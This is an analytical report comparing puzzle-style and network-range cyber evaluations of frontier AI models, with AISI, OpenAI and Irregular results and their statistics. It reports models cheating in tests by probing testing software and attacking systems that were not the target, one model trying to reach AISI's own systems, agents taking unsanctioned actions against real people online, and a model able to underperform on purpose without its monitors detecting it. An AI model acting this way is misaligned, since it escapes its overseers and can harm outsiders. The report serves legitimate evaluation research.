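When a puzzle has one planned route, a tester can compare the agent's actions with the author's solution. A range is supposed to let the agent choose its own route, so an unplanned route may be either a success or a breach of the rules.

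Suppose an agent in the payroll network finds a forgotten second account that can read the database. Nobody planned this route, but it should count because a real intruder could have used it. Now suppose the agent instead takes control of the hypervisor and reads the payroll record from there. Criminals attack hypervisors in real companies too, but this one belongs to the testers, so the agent has broken out of the range. The two routes may require similar skills, and only the rules of the test distinguish the valid route from the breach. Other cases are harder to classify, such as the router error in Zero Energy, which was part of the range but gave the models unintended access.

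AISI relies on written rules to decide what counts as cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that helps reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. An action can meet this definition without any intention to deceive. To apply it, testers must state the scope clearly, which is easier for one server than for a simulated company.

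AISI examined five models and found attempted cheating in all of them, although nobody had prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with at least one attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
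| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, two models could easily differ by up to about four percentage points by chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is larger than that, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the details of a model's training substantially influence how much it cheats.

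The attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the testing software for answers. The published rates combine AISI's cyber tasks, so they can't be used to tell whether open ranges lead to more cheating than puzzles do.

An AI monitor produced these figures by reading each run's full record of reasoning and actions. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. However, any remaining false alarms would inflate the rates, so the true rates could also be somewhat lower.

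The percentages count attempts, including those that failed. AISI also has people review the records behind the capability results it publishes, and as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in any of them. The review makes it less likely that cheating inflated the published scores, but it takes time, and a 15-hour attack is much more work to review than a short puzzle. AISI also warns that review may become less effective as models improve.

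Asking models about their conduct or reading their written reasoning cannot replace the review. When AISI asked, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

A setup error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach AISI's own testing systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. Setup errors like this can also distort scores, because failing an impossible task looks the same as lacking skill.

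Inspect Cyber, a software package AISI has published for building cyber tests, encourages testers to verify that each task has a solution. Testers usually do this by running a known attack, as the Cybench team does with its own solutions. But failing this check doesn't prove that a range is unsolvable. When Jiang and colleagues gave a second model 150 ranges that the first had failed to solve, it solved 12. A range like Zero Energy has no planned route, and therefore no known attack to run, so its builders may learn that it has a solution only when someone solves it.

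In late July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 range runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI has found no harm from this. It had deliberately allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. In a number of runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted the same way.

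AISI responded by adding finer controls on network access to its ranges and more checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. It is also introducing monitoring that can block a forbidden action during a run, whereas in July its general security monitoring raised the alarm only afterwards. Testers now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. For the Zero Energy tests, AISI kept the internet off. This prevented the agents from acting against outsiders or looking up answers online, but it also meant they couldn't download tools and documentation as a human attacker could.

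## The same models scored in both formats by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI runs many of the same models on puzzles and on ranges, so its results allow a comparison that builders' accounts can't provide. The comparison is imperfect because the two formats differ in length, token budget and scoring. AISI also has dozens of puzzles but had only two ranges when it published most of these results. Still, if two models score alike in one format and far apart in the other, the discrepancy is due to either the format or chance, and the number of attempts gives some idea of which.

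### The narrow tasks and the two ranges

AISI calls its CTF-style challenges narrow tasks. It had 95 of them when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The harder tasks, which AISI built with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, cover reverse engineering, exploiting errors in how programs use memory, breaking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware.

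AISI grades each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it. The last column shows how many tasks at each level are in a 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
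| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Most of the subset is now too easy to tell leading models apart. The Decoder reports that they have all solved every basic task since at least February 2026. An average over the whole subset therefore understates differences on the expert tasks. If two models differed by 20 percentage points on those tasks and nowhere else, their averages would differ by only about 2 points.

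The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its goal as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The agent starts without login credentials and has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between hosts and do some reverse engineering. The 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the designers grouped them into nine milestones. In Cooling Tower, the seven-step industrial range, the agent must get through ordinary office IT before it can attack the control system.

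The ranges are realistic in that a model has to combine different skills across several hosts over a long time. Their unrealistic features mostly help the attacker. The agent has network access from the start, the designers planted a route to the goal, and there are no defenders to respond to alarms. AISI concludes only that a model that succeeds on The Last Ones can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. AISI also normally tests models with the developers' cyber filters switched off, so the scores measure what a model is capable of rather than what a member of the public could get it to do.

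### Results in order of publication

No model had finished either range before April 2026, when AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview. The table combines those results with scores from AISI's GPT-5.5 evaluation a few weeks later and its May post on the pace of progress. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the full solves. A dash marks a result that AISI either plotted without giving a number or left out.

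| Published in 2026 | Model | Expert tasks | Full solves of The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 | Full solves of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | 22 | None |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 16 | None |
| About 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | About 22 | None |
| About 1 May | Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | About 22 | None |
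| About 1 May | GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 16 or fewer | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 (31–83%) | – | 3 of 10 (11–60%) |
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 (11–60%) | – | None |

The April expert scores are averages over five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The range scores come from ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI does not explain why GPT-5.5's full solves rose from two to three.

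McFadyen and colleagues explain why Mythos Preview rose from three to six. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development, and the later one produced the May results. AISI concludes that a model's measured ability can jump without any new release.

### Two expert scores for one model

Neither AISI's April post nor The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 results explains why Mythos Preview's expert score fell from 73% to 68.6%. The newer checkpoint is unlikely to be the reason, because the GPT-5.5 comparison still lists three full solves of The Last Ones for Mythos Preview. That was the first checkpoint's result, and the newer one did better on the ranges.

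The two Mythos Preview scores may differ by only five attempts. The Decoder gives four expert scores to one decimal place: the three in the table and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. On the same tasks, 73% would mean 77 successes, five more than the 72 for Mythos Preview's other score. Rerunning the tests, regrading a single task, or adding and removing a few tasks could easily produce a difference of that size.

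The discrepancy matters mainly because the leading models' scores are so close. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would be three attempts out of 105, which The Decoder reports is within the margin of error. The April figure for Mythos Preview would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 of 105 attempts, which would give a 95% interval of about 59% to 77% if the attempts were independent. But they were repeated attempts at only 21 tasks. Because a model nearly always solves some of these tasks and never solves others, the interval is probably too wide for its success rate on this set. It is probably too narrow as an estimate of how the model would do on other expert-level tasks, since 21 tasks are a small sample.

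### How much ten attempts can tell

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method. If a model succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts, the interval contains every true success rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In other words, it keeps the rates that would not make the observed result surprising. Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

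For three successes in ten, the interval is 11% to 60%, or 7% to 65% with a more cautious exact method. By either method, a model that never finished in ten attempts could have a true success rate of one in five. If its attempts had gone slightly differently, AISI might have called it the first model to solve the range.

The newer Mythos checkpoint solved The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, but that isn't good evidence that it is better at the range. If both had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts each would produce a gap of at least three solves about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a 30% success rate from one with a 60% success rate, testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each. AISI says a 100-million-token range run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 42 runs would cost around $3,600, which a government institute can afford.

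The average number of steps completed gives credit for partial progress, but the 32 steps in a run are not independent tests, because an agent that stalls early scores zero on every later step. Testers therefore still have only ten runs from which to judge how much the average might vary.

Having only two ranges adds another kind of uncertainty. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A collection of 95 tasks includes many gains alongside these setbacks, but with a single range, testers can't tell whether it is one of the tasks on which newer models do worse.

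### What failing Cooling Tower shows

The first Mythos checkpoint could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI warns against taking this as a sign that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's IT sections. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, according to The Decoder.

Because the steps come in order, an agent that never gets past the office network can't attack the industrial controller. It gets the same result whether it could complete all of the industrial steps or none of them. Even a model with perfect industrial skills would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts if it got through the office network only 5% of the time.

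The newer checkpoint's three full solves are more informative, since each run must have included the industrial part. Its seven failures are hard to interpret without knowing where each run stopped. Testers could measure industrial skill directly by starting the agent just beyond the office network, with whatever access it would have gained by then.

### Whether ranges separate models that puzzles put close together

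AISI summed up the April results as continued improvement on CTF challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Among the leading closed models, there is only weak evidence that ranges reveal differences that CTF challenges miss, though AISI's summary could suggest that they do.

GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint performed similarly in both formats. Their scores on expert tasks were about three points apart. On The Last Ones, they differed by one full solve and averaged roughly the same number of steps.

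Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.4 in both formats. On expert tasks, the gap was 16 percentage points, or 17 successes out of 105 if the count above is right, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Mythos Preview fully solved The Last Ones three times and GPT-5.4 never did, but if both models had a true solve rate of 15%, a gap of at least three would appear about one time in nine. The expert tasks were therefore better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger.

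Measured by steps completed along the chain, the improvement was also similar in size to the one on expert tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged at most 16 of the 32 steps (50%) and Mythos Preview averaged 22 (69%), while on expert tasks they scored 52% and 69%. The improvement looks like a sudden leap mostly because of counting only full solves, which can stay at zero while a model completes steadily more steps.

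Puzzles stop distinguishing between models when the models solve nearly all of them, and AISI's suite has partly reached that point. Six of the tasks behind its time horizons should take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with the cap, and the sixth every time without it. The same models still failed most of their attempts at The Last Ones, at least until the newer Mythos checkpoint, so the range could still show progress.

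Yet Mythos Preview failed around 30% of its attempts at expert tasks, even with 50 million tokens. If the six long tasks came from the same suite, the expert tasks that Mythos Preview kept failing were ones that AISI expected to take a person less than eight hours. The tasks that take people a long time are evidently not always the hardest for models. A time horizon can therefore reach its limit while the expert score still distinguishes between models.

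### How the token budget changes the comparison

A small token budget affects the two formats differently. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With the 2.5 million that AISI allows when it measures time horizons, no model would have completed it, although scores on narrow tasks vary widely at that limit. Someone who compared the formats at that budget could wrongly conclude that models with puzzle skills can't carry out a long attack, when the models had only run out of tokens.

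The 30 million figure fits the relationship AISI found between human time and tokens. The fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task rose roughly as a power of the time a person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long requires about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens. If it took between 1.5 and 4 million, a 20-hour task would take about 30 million on this pattern, although AISI stresses that individual tasks vary a lot.

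Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped much, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on their own private tasks. AISI limited tokens, while Irregular limited turns, allowing up to 1,000. In both sets of tests, success rates kept rising at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and the newer models gained more. Because the tasks and limits differed, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one setup. Part of the gain may have come from the scaffolds, which summarised earlier work so that long runs could continue, but AISI could not say how much.

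The token limit also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI reports that for models released over the previous year, the improvement trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For the strongest recent models, the higher limit raised the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because AISI said in May that its longest narrow task was 12 hours long. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

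McFadyen and colleagues checked whether models were still gaining when their tokens ran out. They had data from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million. All five had also done the CTF tasks. If $y$ is the average score at a given budget, in percentage points, then the rate of improvement near the cap is

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

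which is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a model as having levelled off if this was below 1.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks, but only three of five were still improving on The Last Ones. The two exceptions were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, the later Mythos checkpoint. The paper suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

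The threshold is low, so a model can count as "still improving" after a very small gain. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 attempts, and two extra solves in the second half of the budget would be enough to pass it. On the range, one extra step in one of the five runs would be enough. The result for the newer Mythos checkpoint therefore implies that none of its unfinished runs completed another step after 50 million tokens. Doubling their budget again would probably not have helped.

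This differs from AISI's finding in April that the first checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably improve further with more. The newer checkpoint may have stopped improving sooner, but there were so few runs that one late success would have changed the result.

Larger budgets also show what kind of progress models have made on narrow tasks. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more CTF tasks within reach and solved those tasks more consistently, with the largest gains on harder tasks. They also used fewer tokens. The researchers could not do the same analysis for The Last Ones because it is a single task. A rise from three to six full solves shows that a model has become more reliable on that network, but not how many other networks it could now attack.

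Testers can choose a budget using Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts get far enough to finish. Later it rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts at narrow tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

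### Open-weight models lag further behind on the range

The clearest case of models scoring similarly on puzzles but differently on a range involves open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI compared two of them with earlier closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service. AISI measured each open-weight model's lag as how much earlier a closed model with similar results had come out.

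| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks but averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but scored below a model older than Opus 4.5 on the range. AISI says its other ranges gave broadly consistent results.

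The range's larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the difference. AISI first ran the narrow tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so a model that was poor at using a long run might have looked better there than on the range. But when AISI repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. The repeat also included more expert tasks. The original subset had only eight, with five attempts at each, and 40 attempts per model are too few to rule out a real gap of up to about 20 points.

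GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Starting it at step 12 with a fresh record would help show whether it lacked a skill or had lost track of the attack.

The difference in months is less reliable than the difference in steps because it depends on when comparable closed models came out. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 appeared three months apart, so a model that does slightly worse than Opus 4.6 can seem three months further behind. AISI's headline estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag also fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't the strongest closed model of its time in AISI's tests.

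The lower price of open-weight models may make up for some of this. A full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if its failures are partly due to chance.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a range called The Last Ones (CAISI, 2026). The published assessment includes no results on AISI's narrow tasks because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so we can't tell from it whether Kimi K3 also lags further behind on ranges than on puzzles.

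On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and had one full solve in ten attempts (95% interval 2% to 40%). The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two results were six and seven full solves in ten. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. By AISI's method, that would be a lag of about five months, shorter than GLM-5.2's. But the closed models improved so much in those months that Kimi K3 still trailed the leaders by more than 11 steps.

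The second test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to measure how far a model can get toward turning a given vulnerability into a working attack. Like a CTF challenge, it isolates one kind of skill. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

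Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network at least once but could not finish any of these browser attacks, which probably need a much rarer skill. CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into an overall cyber score for each model. Kimi K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone, so its full solve of The Last Ones did not raise it.

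## Ranges used by AI laboratories and their contractors

AI companies test their own models partly to decide what protections each one needs before release. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which ties protections to levels of dangerous capability. The levels for cybersecurity are High and Critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, a High model could help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can discover such flaws by itself and turn them into new attacks on many well-defended systems, if it has suitable tools and access.

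If a model can't finish an easy attack even with help, it is probably below the threshold, provided it had good tools and performed as well as it could. If it finishes the attack, the testers learn only that it can attack a network like that one, which may be far less than the threshold requires. Puzzles and ranges with a planted route are therefore better for showing that a model is below High than for showing that it has reached Critical.

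### OpenAI's two scenarios of July 2025

OpenAI used both capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges to test ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It published the results in a system card, a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards.

The puzzles were more than 100 public CTF challenges at high-school, college and professional level. All of the college and professional challenges, and most of the high-school ones, required at least two linked exploitation steps, so even this set tested some chaining. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. Under the usual formula, one success in 16 attempts gives a pass@12 of 75%, although the average success rate is only 6%. Pass@12 is useful for testing whether a model has a skill at all, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

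OpenAI had recently replaced its challenge set with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It retested two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, for comparison. ChatGPT agent did slightly better than them on the college challenges and slightly worse on the others.

OpenAI designed two scenarios for the range tests. One, Online Retailer, imitates the network of a small web shop. The agent starts on a Linux machine, and the network also has a Windows machine, a server that builds and deploys new code, a web server running an open-source shop package, and cloud storage holding the sensitive data the agent must steal. The planned attack route combines misconfigurations, such as a service that requires no login, with known web vulnerabilities.

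The other scenario, Privilege Escalation, has only two Linux machines. The agent must find a weak password, move to the second machine and gain higher privileges there. OpenAI describes this scenario as closer to a CTF challenge than a network exercise and included it as an easier check of multi-step ability.

OpenAI gave the agents three levels of help. In the normal setting, they received only the goal and a login key. In the second, they also had a rough plan of the attack, and in the third, part of the code for a solution. OpenAI ran Online Retailer 30 times in each setting and Privilege Escalation 16 times. It reported pass@12 for the first two settings and pass@1 for the third.

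No model completed either scenario without help or with the plan. With the partial code, all three completed both scenarios with high accuracy. The plan gave the models a strategy and they still failed, so they must have had trouble carrying out some of the steps.

In the intermediate results for Online Retailer, models working without help found the build server and the web server but rarely got further. With the plan, they reliably found the shop's login page and its password, then failed to find a way to run their own commands on the server. ChatGPT agent identified the web server's username more often than the other models, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name instead of getting it by breaking into the build server. OpenAI also left some necessary steps out of these results because it could not reliably detect them in the logs.

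Thirty failures don't rule out occasional success. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 30 runs about one time in five, but someone who ran it 12 times would have a 46% chance of at least one success. The intermediate results are more reassuring than the lack of successes, because models that stall well short of the goal are unlikely to have just missed it. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent was comparable to o3 and below the High threshold.

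### From ruling out High to assessing Critical

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It also reports that OpenAI warned that some upcoming models might reach the High level.

The size of that jump depends on the measure. If these scores were also pass@12 and every challenge was equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have risen from about 2.6% to 11%. If each model instead always solved some challenges and never solved the others, that rate would have risen by the full 49 points.

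OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes its first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. Five months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical when it released the model on 3 September.

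A scenario like Online Retailer could not have settled that question, because an agent could complete it every time using known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, without finding a new flaw or facing a well-protected system. Tests on real software are closer to the definition. The targets in RemoteExploitBench, for example, include widely used business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI also rates Critical, completed 95% of its tasks on this benchmark. In tests without access to source code, however, it found only 40.3% of the vulnerabilities.

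OpenAI considers three kinds of disaster: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into international finance. For each, it asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find vulnerabilities, develop reliable exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. Puzzles can test finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits separately, but chaining steps and sustaining an intrusion require a longer exercise, so ranges are still relevant to that part of the assessment.

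OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the cyber evaluations that inform the Critical assessment separately from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold, according to a passage from the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Low scores may also be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Those tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they aren't evidence that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary cyber tests. But a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous skill now has to consider whether a failure was deliberate, a doubt that doesn't arise when an attack succeeds.

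Once OpenAI has rated a model Critical, it can use puzzles to test the model's safeguards. Outside testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. A jailbreak may get past the refusals but leave the model too impaired to do useful work. OpenAI checks cyber jailbreaks for this with a small part of ExploitBench, the set of browser vulnerabilities on which AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, and then with the full set. Screening many prompts this way on a range would be slow and expensive. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

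### How CyScenarioBench tests planning and recovery

Irregular tests models for developers on both single tasks and long scenarios. Its scenario collection, CyScenarioBench, is built around attack trees, which are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it branching out below. Each step has preconditions that must already be true for it to work.

In the payroll network described earlier, the agent needs both a connection to the protected segment and an account that can read the database. The nightly backup account can read it. If another forgotten account can too, the tree has a branch for each account.

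The tree helps testers classify failures. An agent that tries to open the database before it can reach the protected segment has made a planning mistake, while one that is in the right place with the right password but types a faulty command has made an execution mistake. A final score of zero would not distinguish between the two.

An agent can also change the network in ways that spoil its plan. For example, if it locks the backup account by guessing the password too often, it has to notice that this branch is closed and try the other one. Irregular records how well agents recover from such errors, along with wrong choices between branches, plans that lead nowhere and steps that would be impossible in the network's actual state.

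The collection tests models at three levels. A task tests one skill, a path follows one branch of the tree, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes. Comparing the levels can show whether a model that has the individual skills fails when it has to put them in order. The comparison works only if the separate tasks are about as hard as the same steps within the campaign.

To create a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents, identifies the attacker's decisions and constraints, turns them into an attack tree and builds a new network around it. This should preserve the links between hosts that Ghanem found missing from generated ranges. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or recorded meetings in which someone mentions a password. Irregular says its monitoring tools also respond to the agent's actions, a feature AISI's ranges lacked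 in July 2026. However, CyScenarioBench uses containers, which AISI had rejected for its own ranges because they made it harder to mix operating systems.

Irregular acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour of a real company. It also says that its tools for measuring how errors build up over long runs are still crude, and that the collection doesn't yet properly cover several agents working together.

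### How SOLVE+ rates a whole scenario

Irregular also needs a way to compare the difficulty of scenarios. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a system that rates each step on six abilities:

- finding vulnerabilities;
- developing exploits;
- gathering information;
- avoiding detection;
- deceiving people;
- planning and coordinating the operation.

The people who write a scenario assign its scores before any model attempts it, using written descriptions of each level, and a colleague reviews the scores. For example, one scale for gathering information gives 0 if the task states the exact target and 8 if the attacker has to search many environments in several rounds, with some misleading sources. Noise in a network therefore raises its rating, although the writers still have to judge by how much.

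Planning receives one score for the whole scenario. Within each step, the other five scores $c_1,\dots,c_5$ combine into a step score

$$s = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{c_i} - 4\right).$$

The step's score depends mostly on its hardest ability. If developing the exploit scores 3.0, avoiding detection 1.9 and everything else 0, the step scores 3.2. If two abilities score 3.0 and the rest 0, it scores 3.7. The 4 ensures that abilities that score 0 add nothing.

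The $n$ step scores then combine in the same way, and a fifth of the planning score $o$ goes on top:

$$\text{SOLVE+} = \frac{o}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n-1)\right).$$

Irregular's worked example is a public ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0, the planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84, and the scenario's total is 5.4. Irregular regards scores below 4 as easy and scores from 4 to 6.9 as medium, so the scenario is medium even though each step is easy.

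Irregular's formula for combining steps matches the earlier arithmetic of long chains if a step with score $s$ succeeds with probability $e^{-k(e^s-1)}$, where $k$ depends on the attacker's skill. A step with score 0 then always succeeds, and multiplying the probabilities of independent steps gives exactly the probability for the combined score. For example, if steps with a score of 3.0 succeed 95% of the time, a chain of 32 has a combined score of 6.4 and succeeds 19% of the time. Irregular doesn't derive its formula this way, but on this reading the planning term represents the extra difficulty of coordinating the steps.

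Under the formula, one very hard step also outweighs many easy ones. Even with the maximum of 2 points for planning, those 32 steps would score 8.4, less than a single step at 9.0. Readers can't tell from the total alone whether a scenario is closer to one hard step or many easy ones, so Irregular recommends publishing the step scores as well.

SOLVE+ estimates how hard a scenario is for people, not how well a model did. AISI's results on its longest tasks showed that models have different strengths from people, so a scenario with a higher rating may be easier for a particular model than one with a lower rating. The system is at version 0.5, and Irregular describes its limit of two points for planning as a current best estimate. The rating leaves out general programming, which Irregular thinks other tests cover, and anything that requires being physically near the target.

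### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in both formats

Irregular published two reports on OpenAI models in 2026. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* came first, and a September report compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Both also cover FrontierCyber, a collection of tests on real products without planted weaknesses. The percentages in the table are average success rates, and a dash marks a figure that Irregular didn't give.

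| Measure | Sol, earlier report | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Scenarios solved at least once | 7 of 11 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Single tasks: network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: vulnerabilities and exploits | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Single tasks solved at least once | 22 of 22 | – | 20 of 22 |

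Models can rank differently by average success rate than by the number of tasks they solve at least once. Sol solved all 22 single tasks at least once in the earlier report and Astra solved only 20 in September, but Astra's average success rate in September was higher than Sol's in all three areas. Since Astra never failed a task on network attacks or on vulnerabilities and exploits, both unsolved tasks must have been about avoiding detection. Sol might have solved them only occasionally, or Irregular might have changed the tasks or the number of attempts.

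Counting a scenario as solved if a model succeeds at least once also makes strong and weak models look more alike as the number of attempts grows. If every scenario were equally hard, a model with a 27% success rate per attempt would solve 79% of them at least once in five attempts, while one with a 59% success rate would solve 99%. With 20 attempts, both would solve nearly all of them.

The doubling on scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Astra gained 32 points, while Sol's scores shifted by only 1 to 6 points between the two reports. With ten scenarios, the uncertainty depends mainly on how much the gain varied among them. If the standard deviation was 30 points, the 95% margin would be about plus or minus 21 points, which still leaves a clear improvement on this kind of scenario.

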